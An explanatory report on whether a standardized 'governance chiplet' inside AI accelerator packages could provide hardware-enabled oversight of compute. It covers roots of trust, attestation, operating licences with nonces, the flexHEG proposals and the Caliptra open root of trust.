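# Could a standardized governance chiplet carry hardware-enabled AI oversight?

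## What a governance chiplet would be

A governance chiplet is a proposed piece of silicon that would sit inside the package of every AI accelerator, beside the silicon that does the arithmetic. It would identify the accelerator, report on its use to someone other than the owner and, in the stronger versions, keep it from running without permission. Every vendor would include the same part, made to one open design. No known law requires one, and nobody appears to have built one.

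Interest in hardware-enabled oversight comes from a lack of trust between rival states. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that major states will hesitate to regulate their own AI industries without credible assurance that their competitors are doing the same. Ordinary inspection would give that assurance only by exposing technical secrets, and it is hard to find an inspector whom all the major powers would trust. The paper proposes building the checks into the hardware instead. Accelerators suit this purpose because developers need them in huge numbers and few companies make them. Oversight could also be limited to a tiny share of chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all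 chips produced as of 2023.

### Inside the package

An accelerator sold to a data centre as a single part usually contains several pieces of silicon, called dies, under one lid. One or more compute dies hold the circuits that multiply matrices. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to them and hold the model's weights and the intermediate results of the calculation. Both commonly rest on an interposer, a thin layer that carries very fine wiring between them. The sealed assembly, including its contacts to the circuit board, is called the package. According to Achronix's *Chiplets Built with Speedcore eFPGA IP*, a vendor's product page, an organic substrate is the cheapest material for that wiring but does not allow the densest connections, while a silicon interposer allows the densest, works with HBM and costs the most.

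Ramamurthy (2021), in *Chiplet Technology & Heterogeneous Integration*, defines a chiplet as a die optimized to work in a package alongside other chiplets, and adds that it would not normally work as a packaged part by itself. A security chip on the circuit board is therefore not a chiplet, although it could run the same code as a governance chiplet. Accelerator makers already use chiplets. AMD (2024) says it has worked on them for ten years, and its 2023 MI300X accelerator combines side-by-side and stacked dies. In AMD's design, a central "anchor" chiplet manages power for all the others, so a governance chiplet would join a package in which another die already has that control.

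Dies in one package exchange data over a die-to-die link. The main open standard for such links is UCIe (Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express), and the UCIe Consortium's *UCIe 2.0 Specification* (2024) lists an open chiplet ecosystem as its first guiding principle. The UCIe Consortium (2023) divides the link into a physical layer that moves the bits, an adapter above it that makes delivery reliable, and a protocol layer on top that defines how to interpret them. A designer can use PCIe or CXL, both established standards for connecting processors to devices, as the protocol layer, or stream data in some other protocol. Electronic Design's *On-Package Chiplet Innovations with UCIe* gives UCIe 3.0 as the current version.

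The UCIe standard lets vendors define their own protocols over the link between chiplets. Tom's Hardware reports that the Korean company Rebellions did this for its recent Rebel 100 accelerator, which joins four chiplets through UCIe. Two vendors can therefore both follow UCIe and still build dies that cannot communicate with each other. A common governance chiplet would require vendors to agree on protocols as well as the connection.

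### Root of trust, boot and attestation

A chip's root of trust is a small hardware block that nothing else on the chip checks. All the other security checks depend on it working correctly. It usually holds a secret key and a small amount of code that can't be changed, and it runs first when the power comes on.

Before the root of trust hands control to the next piece of firmware (the low-level code that operates a device), it can perform secure boot, measured boot, or both. In secure boot, it checks the manufacturer's signature on that firmware and halts if the signature is wrong. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a companion feature, rollback protection, which compares the firmware's version number with a value in secure memory so that an owner cannot go back to an old version with a known vulnerability. In measured boot, the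 chip computes a cryptographic fingerprint of each piece of firmware as it loads and stores the fingerprints where later software cannot rewrite them, but it does not block any firmware.

Attestation lets an outsider check that record. The outsider sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip uses the secret key to sign the number together with its stored fingerprints, then sends back the result. The signature shows which chip answered, the fingerprints show what firmware it loaded, and the random number shows that the owner is not replaying an old reply.

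Mechanisms like these are already common. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives everyday examples in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). It reports that Google uses on-chip mechanisms to verify remotely that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised, and that similar mechanisms keep unauthorized applications off the iPhone. Rival vendors also share Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that they build into their own chips. Chiplet designers have adopted the same ideas, and the UCIe Consortium's *UCIe Tutorial* (2023) lists secure boot and the authentication of chiplet firmware among the functions of a chiplet system.

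But ordinary attestation covers only the firmware, so a chip can prove that it started up in an approved state and then be used for three months in a training run that a treaty forbids.

### A ladder of four functions

"Hardware-enabled oversight" can mean anything from a serial number to a kill switch, so people who argue about it can easily have different things in mind. It can be divided into four functions, each requiring more of the hardware than the last: identifying the chip, reporting its location, verifying its workload, and preventing it from operating.

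Identification requires little more than a root of trust and a key that the owner cannot copy. A regulator with a register of keys could confirm that a particular accelerator is genuine and runs approved firmware. The other functions depend on identification, because a report about location or workload is of little use if nobody can tell which chip it concerns.

Reporting location also requires a measurement. A trusted server, called a "landmark", sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds cannot have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away. Network delays make the estimate less precise, but they can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. The method works only if the signing key stays in the chip. An owner who copied the key to another machine could leave that machine near the landmark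 and ship the accelerator abroad. The main reason for wanting this function is to detect smuggling. O'Gara and colleagues expect that honest owners could also use it to show cheaply that they still hold their chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, also concerns chip location.

Verifying a workload is much harder, because the security hardware needs some information about what the accelerator computes. Petrie and Aarne list five possible sources: the contents of memory, the instructions sent to the accelerator, network traffic, performance counters and power draw. How trustworthy each source is depends on where the checking hardware sits.

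*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report from the same research programme, describes how a chip-level check could enforce a treaty that caps the computation used to train any one model. Each accelerator would have a security processor that tracks how many arithmetic operations went into an intermediate result and passes that figure along with the result as a kind of receipt. The next processor would add its own work. An auditor could then follow the receipts back to the randomly initialized model and sum them. To protect trade secrets, the processors could reduce the full account to a statement that reveals only that a model with a certain fingerprint took fewer than some number of operations to train.

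That scheme needs security processors that can authenticate messages to each other across a whole cluster. A lighter approach uses the trusted execution environments in existing processors, protected areas that can prove what software they loaded. EQTY Lab, a company that Petrie and Aarne discuss, signs a record of the software at the start of a job and then of the data and code that follow. The record is hard to forge, but it doesn't stop the developer from running a different job without one. Even a perfect view of the computation may not reveal the user's intent. Petrie and colleagues point out in their 2025 overview that a chip searching software for vulnerabilities cannot determine whether its user means to repair them or exploit them.

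A governance chiplet could block an accelerator from running as well as measure its use. The usual method is an operating licence, a signed permission that expires. In the version Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2024, each licence also includes the oldest firmware version allowed. The security processor blocks the accelerator if it has run too long without a new licence or if its firmware is too old. Licences can arrive through any channel, so a data centre with no internet connection could still receive them, perhaps every three months. Signing a licence could require a minimum number of parties from a group, so that no single government could impose a restriction alone. Measuring how long the accelerator has run is difficult, because a processor that counts clock cycles instead of reading a secure clock would let an owner leave chips idle and save up running time for later.

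A security die that only sits next to the compute die can produce reports, but to block the accelerator from operating, it must control a function the accelerator needs, such as its data traffic or its permission to execute instructions. This control is called gating, and it accounts for most of the difficulty of blocking operation, the chiplet's strongest function.

A guarantee about future use also needs stronger physical defences than verification does. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence enough for verification, because an inspector who finds broken seals on many devices has the information they need. But an owner who has decided to break the rules openly will not care about leaving evidence. To guarantee future use, Petrie and Aarne therefore want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can get round the checks.

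The ladder ranks the functions by how demanding they are, but a function does not necessarily include the one below it. A licence scheme, for example, can work without any information about the workload. CNAS compares its version to the product keys that unlock proprietary software, which do not reveal what the customer types.

### Where the proposal comes from

In January 2024, CNAS set out much of the policy when it proposed a hardened security module on all high-performance data-centre AI chips. The module would block a chip unless its firmware, software and any required operating licence were valid and current. CNAS wanted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead the effort and write technical standards and reference implementations for the whole industry. It estimated that leading firms could do the technical work in 18 months to four years. It also expected that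 governments could mandate the features first and decide later whether to use them. CNAS described the module by its functions and did not commit to putting it on a separate die.

The idea of a separate chip came in August 2024, with the interim report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Petrie and colleagues described an open-source, standardized processor between the accelerator and the outside world, with a tamper-responsive enclosure around both chips. They called it the secure processor, and later papers call it the guarantee processor. They preferred a separate chip to a block inside the accelerator because outsiders could audit it more easily than part of a closed design, and because different accelerators could reuse it. They also recognized that anyone who intercepted accelerators in the supply chain, before or after the second chip was attached, might obtain unrestricted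 ones. As a remedy, a footnote proposes pairing the two chips cryptographically so that the accelerator cannot run without the specific chip it was paired with.

Two April 2025 papers commissioned by the British research agency ARIA describe the idea in more detail. In the overview, Petrie and colleagues outline a possible path in which US export rules and commercial demand for security produce a design that "might even be standardized", and governments then mandate it for certain uses. They recommend work on an open design block that could become either a separate chip or part of a larger one. In the technical paper, Petrie and Aarne mention a chiplet by name, writing that future accelerators could carry the guarantee processor "as a standalone chiplet, or as a part of another die".

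The chiplet is one of several options in that paper. The guarantee processor could also be a plug-in card, or it could take over the network interface controller, the component that connects an accelerator to the wider cluster. The paper describes a separate architecture for this last option. Petrie and Aarne also consider using the memory. If HBM makers succeed in adding processors to their stacks, the checks could run inside a chiplet that every leading accelerator already needs.

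A chiplet would also take years to come into wide use, because manufacturers can only add it when they assemble new accelerators. That puts it among the changes that Petrie and Aarne class as integrated hardware. They estimate that it would take one to four years to get such changes into all the leading designs, and that the previous generation would stay useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years.

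The mandated, standardized chiplet thus combines published ideas: universal coverage and licensing from CNAS, an open and separate processor from the interim report, and the chiplet form from Petrie and Aarne. Two flexHEG prototypes are more modest, and neither is a die in an accelerator's package. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues reported an effort to assemble a proof of concept from off-the-shelf components for under $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor, and said that it was not meant to satisfy all their security requirements. The other prototype measures an accelerator's power draw from outside.

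### The disagreement

Supporters of the common chiplet want one small part that every government and company can examine, whichever accelerator uses it. Each vendor could instead build many of the same functions into its own compute die as a design block, and engineers who favour this see little reason to put these controls on a separate die. Opponents of any mandate reject both arrangements because they consider compulsory control hardware dangerous in any form.

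Much of the disagreement depends on hardware questions that nobody has yet tested on a real governance chiplet. These include whether an owner could remove, replace or bypass the chiplet, how much of the accelerator's work it could observe, and how much that would cost and slow the accelerator down. Another is whether a single flaw or stolen key could disable every accelerator in the world if they all carried the same design.

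## The case for one common, auditable security chiplet

Outsiders have little hope of checking a whole accelerator, because a chip like Nvidia's H100 has about 80 billion transistors and vendors generally keep such designs secret. Supporters of a common chiplet want to move the few functions that outsiders must trust into a part whose design is small enough to publish in full. Most of the published arguments come from the flexHEG researchers, who want an open guarantee processor but do not insist on a separate die. Only some of their arguments favour a chiplet in particular, and the rest apply to any small, open design.

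### A design that outsiders can read

Petrie and Aarne argue that a dedicated guarantee processor can be much easier to audit than a full accelerator. It can be smaller and simpler, its designers are under less pressure to make it fast, and publishing its design would not reveal the vendor's trade secrets. Reviewers could study the published circuits and compare them with scans of randomly selected finished chips.

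The chiplet's size depends on its job. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) estimates that a circuit able to check a licence and block the chip would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, although he would spread thousands of these circuits across the compute die. Verifying workloads takes far more transistors. Petrie and Aarne would like a processor with roughly 1/192 of the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, so that it can recheck the work of one of that chip's 192 main processing units. Reviewers could plausibly understand every gate of a chiplet that only handled licences, but one that recomputed samples of an AI workload would be a substantial processor and much harder to review.

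Vendors already build security into their chips, so supporters of a common chiplet have to explain why a new design is necessary. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, answer that commercial designers prepare for milder threats than an attack by a state. Chip companies also rush to release products before their competitors do, and buyers are poorly equipped to judge a chip's security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) notes that commercial vendors leave physical attacks out of their threat models, and that memory isolation on Blackwell depends on a protected environment in the host CPU, outside the accelerator. This may be enough for a customer who wants to keep hackers out, but it is much less useful to an overseer who worries about the customer, since the customer owns the CPU and can open the server.

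A published design can still contain deliberate flaws. Some have speculated that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two published encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that engineers from rival states design the system together and justify each choice to one another, so that any choice nobody can justify stands out. They expect joint design to matter most for the physical enclosure, because mathematical proofs of correctness work better on logic and firmware than on tamper-proofing.

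Once reviewers had approved a common design, their work would count for every accelerator that used it. Without a common design, governments would have to examine each vendor's security system and repeat the work for each generation. They would also struggle to spread a good system from one vendor to the others. As Aarne and Petrie note, a vendor's security features may be so entangled with its own CPU and GPU that other manufacturers could not copy them alone.

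Supporters doubt that vendors will pay for an open design on their own. An essay from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes a three-year public programme of around $30 million to build a mature prototype, after which industry would make products to the open specifications. The essay's author also worked on the flexHEG reports, so this is not an independent endorsement. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working system would cost $10 million to $100 million, and that designing the open guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years.

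But a design block could have nearly all of these advantages, because openness, small size, a shared standard and updatable firmware do not require a separate piece of silicon. Petrie and Aarne themselves suggest that a vendor could dedicate an area of the compute die to the guarantee processor and open only that area to auditors.

A separate governance chiplet does help an inspector who wants to examine the finished silicon as well as the design files. The vendor could hand over the whole chiplet for scanning without exposing the secret circuits on its compute die, which it would have to hand over too if the governance block were built into that die.

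### What separate silicon adds

A security block on the compute die has to be made in the same factory and by the same process as the rest of that die, but a chiplet can be made elsewhere. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, whereas many can make chips on older processes, so a government that distrusted the accelerator's manufacturer would have more choice about who made the security chiplet. A country with no advanced chip industry might even make the chiplet itself. Older processes may also be cheaper, but they produce slower circuits, which hardly matters if the chiplet checks one signature a week but matters a great deal if all of the accelerator's data has to pass through it.

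The chiplet could also have its own development schedule. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* warns that hardware security features take years to develop and that customers must approach accelerator vendors before the architecture is settled, because they cannot influence it afterwards. With a separate die, engineers could add new cryptographic hardware, such as a circuit for quantum-resistant signatures, without redesigning the compute die.

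Server makers already separate components this way at the circuit-board level. Petrie and Aarne describe the Datacenter Secure Control Module, a standard plug-in module for server management and security. An operator can replace the module and keep the motherboard, and manufacturers can use one module with different motherboards. Unlike the module, a chiplet stays in a sealed package for life, so a revision would reach only new accelerators. The vendor would also have to keep the chiplet's connection to the compute die unchanged, because a revision that needed a new signal from the die would require redesigning both.

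Separate silicon helps most when a government does not trust the accelerator's maker. Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement for two rival blocs that cannot agree on a manufacturer. Each bloc makes its own security processor to the same specification, and everything passes through both. If the processors' outputs differ, the accelerator locks. A backdoor in one processor would achieve little without a matching backdoor in the other, and countries outside both blocs could rely on the system if they believed the blocs were not colluding. This arrangement depends on separate silicon because two blocs could hardly each manufacture part of a single compute die.

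This design also has drawbacks. Aarne and Petrie imagine overhead rising from perhaps 5% to 10% of the accelerator's price, and both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the circuit that compares the outputs. Petrie and Aarne add that a single compromised processor could sabotage the accelerator by deliberately producing mismatched outputs. They suggest using three processors and taking a majority vote of their outputs.

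### An ancestor in the wiring between chiplets

Engineers had worked on supervising untrusted chiplets before anyone proposed it for AI governance. *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2019) addresses the risk that a company assembling a system from other firms' chiplets might receive some with malicious circuits. It proposes building the security into the interposer that connects the chiplets. This interposer is "active", meaning that it contains logic as well as wires, whereas most interposers contain only wires.

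The team's example had four processor chiplets, each with 16 small ARM cores, and four memory chiplets. A monitor in the interposer controlled access to each memory chiplet. Whenever a processor chiplet tried to read or write, the monitor checked which chiplet had sent the request, which address it was for and whether the rules allowed that operation. The monitor could also stop a chiplet from writing out a particular value, such as a secret key. It blocked any request that matched no rule by default. The interposer assigned the chiplets' identities, so one chiplet could not send requests under another's identity.

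Nabeel and colleagues simulated several attacks, including an attempt to overwrite another core's results, and the monitors blocked them all. The secured version on a 65-nanometre process used 14.1% more power and had 20.2% more delay than the same system without security. Moving the interposer to an older 90-nanometre process added roughly another 36% to the delay and 13.6% to the power.

The paper also offers an alternative close to a governance chiplet, in which the interposer is plain wiring and the security logic sits in a separate chiplet from a trusted factory. All traffic would have to go through that chiplet, which the team warned might limit bandwidth. The problem would be much worse in an AI accelerator, since an H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, whereas the simulated system was a collection of microcontroller cores running at under 100 megahertz.

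The design shows why the position of the security part matters. Nabeel and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal to stack a security monitor on top of an ordinary processor and have it observe the processor through built-in connections. A malicious manufacturer could tamper with those connections and feed the monitor false data. A governance chiplet that relied on the compute die to report its own activity would have the same weakness, even if the chiplet itself were trustworthy. The interposer avoids this problem because it carries the traffic itself.

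Its threat model differs from that of AI oversight, though. Nabeel and colleagues wanted to protect the system from its components, and did not consider an owner who attacks the package with laboratory tools. They also left out side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from effects such as power use. Their work supports the claim that trusted silicon can monitor and restrict untrusted silicon in the same package, but provides little evidence about whether it can withstand attacks by the owner.

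### Trust on the owner's side

Governments could trust a chiplet that no owner wants. David Dalrymple (known as davidad), who developed the original flexHEG concept, treats the owner's trust as a condition of the whole idea. In his recorded talk *flexHEG*, he divides the problem using three standard computer security terms. Confidentiality means nobody else can read your data, integrity means nobody can alter it, and availability means nobody can stop you from using it or running a computation.

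On confidentiality and integrity, davidad wants the hardware to serve the owner. It must not help an authority spy on the system covertly, even after later firmware updates. Governments would have power over availability. They could block certain computations, even if the owner resisted with secret help from a foreign state, but only under policies they have disclosed. The functions must also work at a site with no outside connection, or with a data diode, a device that lets data in and physically prevents any from going out.

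Protection against future updates is the hardest of these conditions to meet. An owner can read today's firmware without knowing what the chip will accept next year. Davidad's original vision included permanent restrictions on later rules, so that nobody could add a requirement to report back to the authorities. In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues, including Davidad, conclude that early versions probably could not do this. Engineers would have to define a term like "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to check, then enforce the definition with a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever correct. They think the best way to keep the spirit of the original idea would be to use the hardware only for verification, with no forced updates.

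That conclusion is awkward for a chiplet that enforces licences, since the owner must install each required update or lose the use of the accelerator. An open design would help somewhat by letting the owner inspect each update first, but it would not let the owner decline one.

Owner trust does not require a chiplet either. Davidad says the compliance processor "doesn't need to be on a separate die". The original design kept it separate because the team expected to demonstrate the idea with an existing Nvidia processor. For future accelerators, he suggests putting it in an isolated area of the main die, like the Management Engine in many Intel CPUs. That engine is a precedent for the location but hardly for openness, since Petrie and Aarne describe it as closed-source and obfuscated.

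### One licensing cycle

The following sequence takes a governance chiplet through start-up and one renewal. The random number and the usage allowance come from Petrie, and the pairing of the two dies follows the 2024 flexHEG proposal. Nobody has published this exact sequence as a chiplet standard.

1. The power comes on. The chiplet checks and starts its own firmware. Its usage allowance is zero, so it holds back the function that it gates, and the compute die can do no useful work.
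2. The two dies authenticate each other. Each sends a random challenge and checks the signed reply against a key that the factory stored when it paired them. If somebody has substituted either die, the check fails and the accelerator stays off.
3. The chiplet measures the compute die's firmware and adds the fingerprints to the record of its own start-up.
4. The chiplet sends the licensing authority a signed attestation.
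5. With the attestation, the chiplet sends a fresh random number, which cryptographers call a nonce. The owner's ordinary network can carry the message, because nothing in the scheme depends on trusting the network.
6. The authority looks up the accelerator and decides whether to approve it. If it does, it signs a licence that contains the same random number and a usage allowance.
7. The chiplet checks the signature, confirms that the number matches the one it sent, and credits the allowance. It then opens the gate.
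8. As the accelerator works, the chiplet subtracts from the allowance. Before it runs out, the chiplet generates another random number and asks for another licence.

If no licence arrives, the allowance reaches zero and the chiplet closes the gate. In Petrie's design the accelerator then halts. O'Gara and colleagues also allow for a version that keeps running at reduced capacity. Petrie and colleagues suggest falling back to a "baseline ruleset" that would always permit some safe uses, such as work on small clusters or running approved models. They compare it to a bill of rights. Any loophole in it would be hard to close, because the authority could not force owners to update it. In all these versions a new licence restores normal operation. An operator would still want a warning well before the allowance reaches zero, because a sudden halt during a training run could destroy all the work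 since the last saved copy.

The scheme relies on licences that expire because a remote "stop" command would not work. The owner controls what reaches the accelerator and could block the command. If the owner blocks new licences, the accelerator shuts down when its current licence expires.

Petrie's off-switch subtracts one from the allowance for each authorized operation. His earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), proposes counting clock cycles instead, because all AI chips can already count them and engineers could compare several clocks on a chip to detect tampering. For an accelerator running at 1.5 gigahertz, seven days of continuous use comes to about 900 trillion cycles. A chiplet's designers would have to choose its clock source carefully, since the compute die might supply a false signal.

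### Why an old licence does not work twice

A licence is a short piece of data that the owner can copy as often as they like. If it contained only the words "this accelerator may run for seven days", its signature would still be valid a year later, so the owner could load the same licence every week and never contact the authority again.

The random number prevents this. The authority's signature covers both the number and the allowance, so changing either invalidates the signature. After accepting a licence, the chiplet discards that number and generates another for the next request, so the old licence has the wrong number even though its signature is still genuine. A licence for a different accelerator fails for the same reason. The owner also cannot collect licences for future numbers, because those numbers do not exist yet.

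A complete exchange needs both the chiplet's random number and the one that the authority sends to check that an attestation is fresh.

Petrie proposes 128-bit numbers, which allow about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities. If a fleet used 26 million licences over five years, the chance that the next number matched an earlier one would be less than 1 in 10^31. An attacker would do better to tamper with the random number generator so that it repeats numbers. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness to make that harder.

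The chiplet could use a counter instead. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, each licence has an identifier, and the chip accepts only one larger than any it has used before. This avoids relying on good randomness, but the chip has to store the largest identifier in memory that survives power loss and that the owner cannot reset. Petrie considers antifuses, tiny connections that a chip can make but cannot undo. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 of them. But writing an antifuse takes a high voltage from outside the security circuit, and an attacker might cut that supply.

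No secret on the accelerator can be used to produce a licence, because the chiplet stores only the authority's public key, which can check signatures but not create them. An attacker who extracted the chiplet's own private key could forge its attestations but would still need the authority to sign a licence. Control of the authority's private key is therefore critical.

### A fleet of 100,000 accelerators

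A data centre with 100,000 accelerators, all running continuously on seven-day licences, would need about 14,300 signatures a day, or one every six seconds if the renewals are evenly spread. A single server could easily do the cryptography. Checking that each accelerator is still where it should be, and that its owner still qualifies, would take more effort.

Restarts add to the total because, in Petrie's design, the allowance returns to zero whenever the power goes off, and the accelerator then needs another licence. A power cut across the whole site would produce 100,000 requests at once, as many as the authority normally handles in a week. Saving the allowance through a power cut would avoid that surge, but the designers would then have to stop owners from restoring an old, larger allowance.

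Accepting extra licences after restarts could also let an owner build up a reserve by falsely reporting restarts, if each new licence adds to the balance. The random number does not prevent this, because every licence in the reserve would be genuine. The chiplet could cap its balance, or include the current balance in its signed request for the authority to see.

The length of the licence determines both how quickly the authority can stop an accelerator and how much harm a broken connection does. The table assumes that renewals are evenly spread and that each accelerator renews at the last moment.

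| Licence length | Signatures a day | Accelerators stopped after a three-day outage | Longest wait before a refusal takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 day |
| 7 days | about 14,300 | about 43,000 | 7 days |
| 90 days | about 1,100 | about 3,300 | 90 days |

The damage to a large training run is worse than it looks from the numbers. When thousands of accelerators train one model together, they regularly wait for each other's results, so losing a few can stall the rest until the operator rearranges the job. Even with 90-day licences, an outage could interrupt such a run on its first day.

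If every accelerator renewed its seven-day licence early, with half the time left, and the new seven days were added to the remainder, none would stop during the first three and a half days of an outage. The number of signatures would stay the same, but an accelerator that had just renewed could run for ten and a half days after the authority decided to cut it off.

Petrie recommends licences that last at least several days, so that operators have time to restore contact by another route, such as a satellite link or a storage device carried by hand. The random numbers for all 100,000 accelerators would fill only 1.6 megabytes, at 16 bytes each. Longer licences suit isolated sites better, but they would also let a stolen accelerator run for longer and let an owner put off a security update until the licence expired.

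The random number also causes a problem at a site with a data diode, because the chiplet has to send the number out before the authority can sign anything. Petrie and Aarne suggest diodes as a way to deliver frequent licences without letting any data out, and davidad's conditions require the hardware to work behind one. With a counter, the authority could issue the next licence without hearing from the chiplet. But it would then receive no attestation, so it would be licensing an accelerator without knowing what firmware it was running.

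## The case for putting the same functions on the compute die

Vendors can share a security design without using a common chiplet. If every accelerator maker put the same published circuit on its own compute die, outsiders would still have one design to review, and the signals between the security block and the circuits around it would never leave the die. Caliptra already takes this approach to identification and attestation. Petrie's embedded off-switch would extend it to blocking the chip's operation.

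The security argument for integration comes from servers. In many servers, the root of trust is a separate chip on the motherboard that checks firmware arriving over a slow, exposed connection. Google (2024) explains that attackers can bypass such a chip by tampering with the connection, and that a root of trust embedded in the processor is harder to compromise. PC makers have also moved their security chips onto the processor. A governance chiplet falls between the two arrangements because its link to the compute die stays inside the package but still runs between dies. Google draws its own security perimeter around the whole silicon package, so a chiplet would be on the trusted side.

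### How Caliptra identifies a chip

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra in 2022 for all kinds of data-centre chips, including CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators. The CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open-hardware organisation that hosts the project, publishes its specification. The Caliptra block contains a small processor, permanent start-up code, cryptographic circuits and a "key vault" that keeps secret keys away from software. It takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre. It starts and establishes its identity in less than 200 milliseconds, and then its processor is mostly idle until another part of the chip sends it a request.

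A Caliptra identity begins with a random secret that the factory burns into the chip's fuses in scrambled form. At each cold start, the hardware unscrambles the secret, derives a key pair from it and erases the unscrambled copy. The vendor signs a certificate for the public key so outsiders can tell a genuine chip from an imitation. The owner can then burn extra random values into spare fuses, and a second key pair depends on both the factory secret and these values. Once the owner has added the values and registered the resulting key, someone who copied the factory secret before delivery still could not impersonate the chip.

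The later keys also depend on the firmware, under a standard called DICE. If S0 is the secret behind the owner's key, Caliptra computes two more:

- S1 = HMAC(S0, fingerprint of the first firmware stage and the chip's security state)
- S2 = HMAC(S1, fingerprint of the main firmware)

HMAC is a one-way function that mixes a secret with other data. The security state includes whether anyone has switched on debugging access, which can expose a user's data. Each new secret yields a new signing key, and each stage signs a certificate for the next key before handing over control. Changing a single bit of the first stage changes the secret S1, and therefore the secret S2 and both keys. Altered firmware can't impersonate the approved version because it never receives the secret used to derive that version's key.

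These keys cover Caliptra's own firmware. For the rest of the chip, each piece of firmware stores a fingerprint of the next piece in Caliptra before running it. Caliptra then signs the stored fingerprints when an outsider requests an attestation. Caliptra can hold only eight fingerprints before its own firmware loads, and if the chip sends more, attestation has to stay off until the next cold start.

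In this arrangement, known as passive mode, Caliptra signs measurements it receives from the rest of the chip. The first measurement comes from start-up code that the vendor wrote, so a dishonest vendor could supply a false one. Putting the root of trust on the same die doesn't prevent this, though it does make it harder for an owner to alter the report in transit.

### Versions 2.0 and 2.1

Caliptra 2.0, released in April 2025, added a subsystem mode that makes Caliptra the root of trust for the whole chip. Besides recording what the chip has loaded, Caliptra can now check the firmware of a second microcontroller before letting it run. That microcontroller then loads the chip's remaining firmware, requesting Caliptra's authorization for each piece. Version 2.0 also added ML-DSA, a signature algorithm designed to withstand quantum computers.

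Version 2.1 followed in October 2025. The CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced that it included ML-KEM, a related algorithm for exchanging encryption keys, and L.O.C.K., a system for managing the keys of self-encrypting storage drives. Neither version measures what an accelerator computes or includes an operating licence.

*Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), written for Microsoft, puts the complete subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptography and key handling. The quantum-resistant accelerator alone takes 521,368 gates, almost a third of the total (Microsoft, 2025). At four transistors per gate, the conversion Petrie uses, the subsystem has about 6.6 million transistors, excluding memory. That is less than 0.01% of the 80 billion in an H100.

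Caliptra's developers added quantum-resistant signatures to a shared design block, which vendors can use when they design their next chip. This upgrade weakens one argument for a separate die, which is that engineers could add new cryptography without redesigning the compute die. A revised chiplet would still help if someone discovered a weakness after a vendor had finalized its compute die but before it began assembling packages.

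### Four rivals and two large customers

Caliptra began with a disagreement between Microsoft and Google, which wanted different roots of trust in their own and their suppliers' chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, a semiconductor newsletter article from around the time of the launch. AMD had requests from both customers and wanted them to agree on one root of trust. The variety also burdened buyers, and the project's presenters called it a "massive drain" on operations in slides for Hot Chips (2023), a chip-design conference.

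The four founders still run the project and make up its technical committee, which decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, according to the CHIPS Alliance's presentation *Caliptra*. If each company has one vote, such a decision needs three of the four. The committee also decides how to govern the project and license its trademark. Anyone can contribute code after signing an agreement, and anyone can build the block into a chip. The CHIPS Alliance intends vendors to use the code unmodified.

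All four founders are American companies, and no government has a seat. This is hardly a problem for a standard that helps cloud companies check their servers, but a rival state would have little reason to accept treaty verification hardware designed by the same committee.

The founders have also tried to keep Caliptra's job narrow. SemiAnalysis quotes Bryan Kelly, a Microsoft security architect, complaining that good security technologies often weaken when managers put other functions inside the secure boundary. Usage limits for governments would be such an addition. The second microcontroller in version 2.0 offers a possible compromise, because it runs firmware specific to each chip. A vendor could put a licence check there without changing the Caliptra core, but the check would then be outside the common code.

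Large customers did much to spread the standard. After talking to engineers at the launch, SemiAnalysis concluded that Microsoft and Google would require Caliptra in every compute, networking and storage-controller chip supplied to their data centres. For any vendor that wanted their business, such a requirement would work much like a legal mandate. But this was one publication's interpretation of its conversations, and it did not cite a published purchasing rule.

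The CHIPS Alliance itself made a more modest claim in 2025. It described Caliptra as a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server chips, meaning that these companies have committed to including it in future products. Nvidia is not on that list, although it has a seat on the committee.

### Which accelerators contain it

Google comes closest to confirming that its accelerators use Caliptra. It includes Caliptra in its security architecture for the firmware on CPUs, GPUs and TPUs (its own AI accelerators), but does not specify any models. *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025), presented in August 2025, describes an "integrated root-of-trust" that supports secure boot and secure debugging in what was then Google's latest TPU. It does not identify whose design this is, though Caliptra is a reasonable guess.

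The evidence for AMD is weaker. AMD says that its MI455X accelerator, which went on the market in 2026, has a "silicon root of trust" and supports SPDM, a standard protocol that devices use to exchange identities and measurements. Chips with Caliptra can use SPDM, but so can chips with other roots of trust. In its launch statement, AMD (2026) promises secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs, but again does not mention Caliptra.

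Axiado, a smaller company, says it has integrated Caliptra into a product, but that product is a control unit for servers and does none of the AI arithmetic. Bryankel reports "broad adoption" without giving examples.

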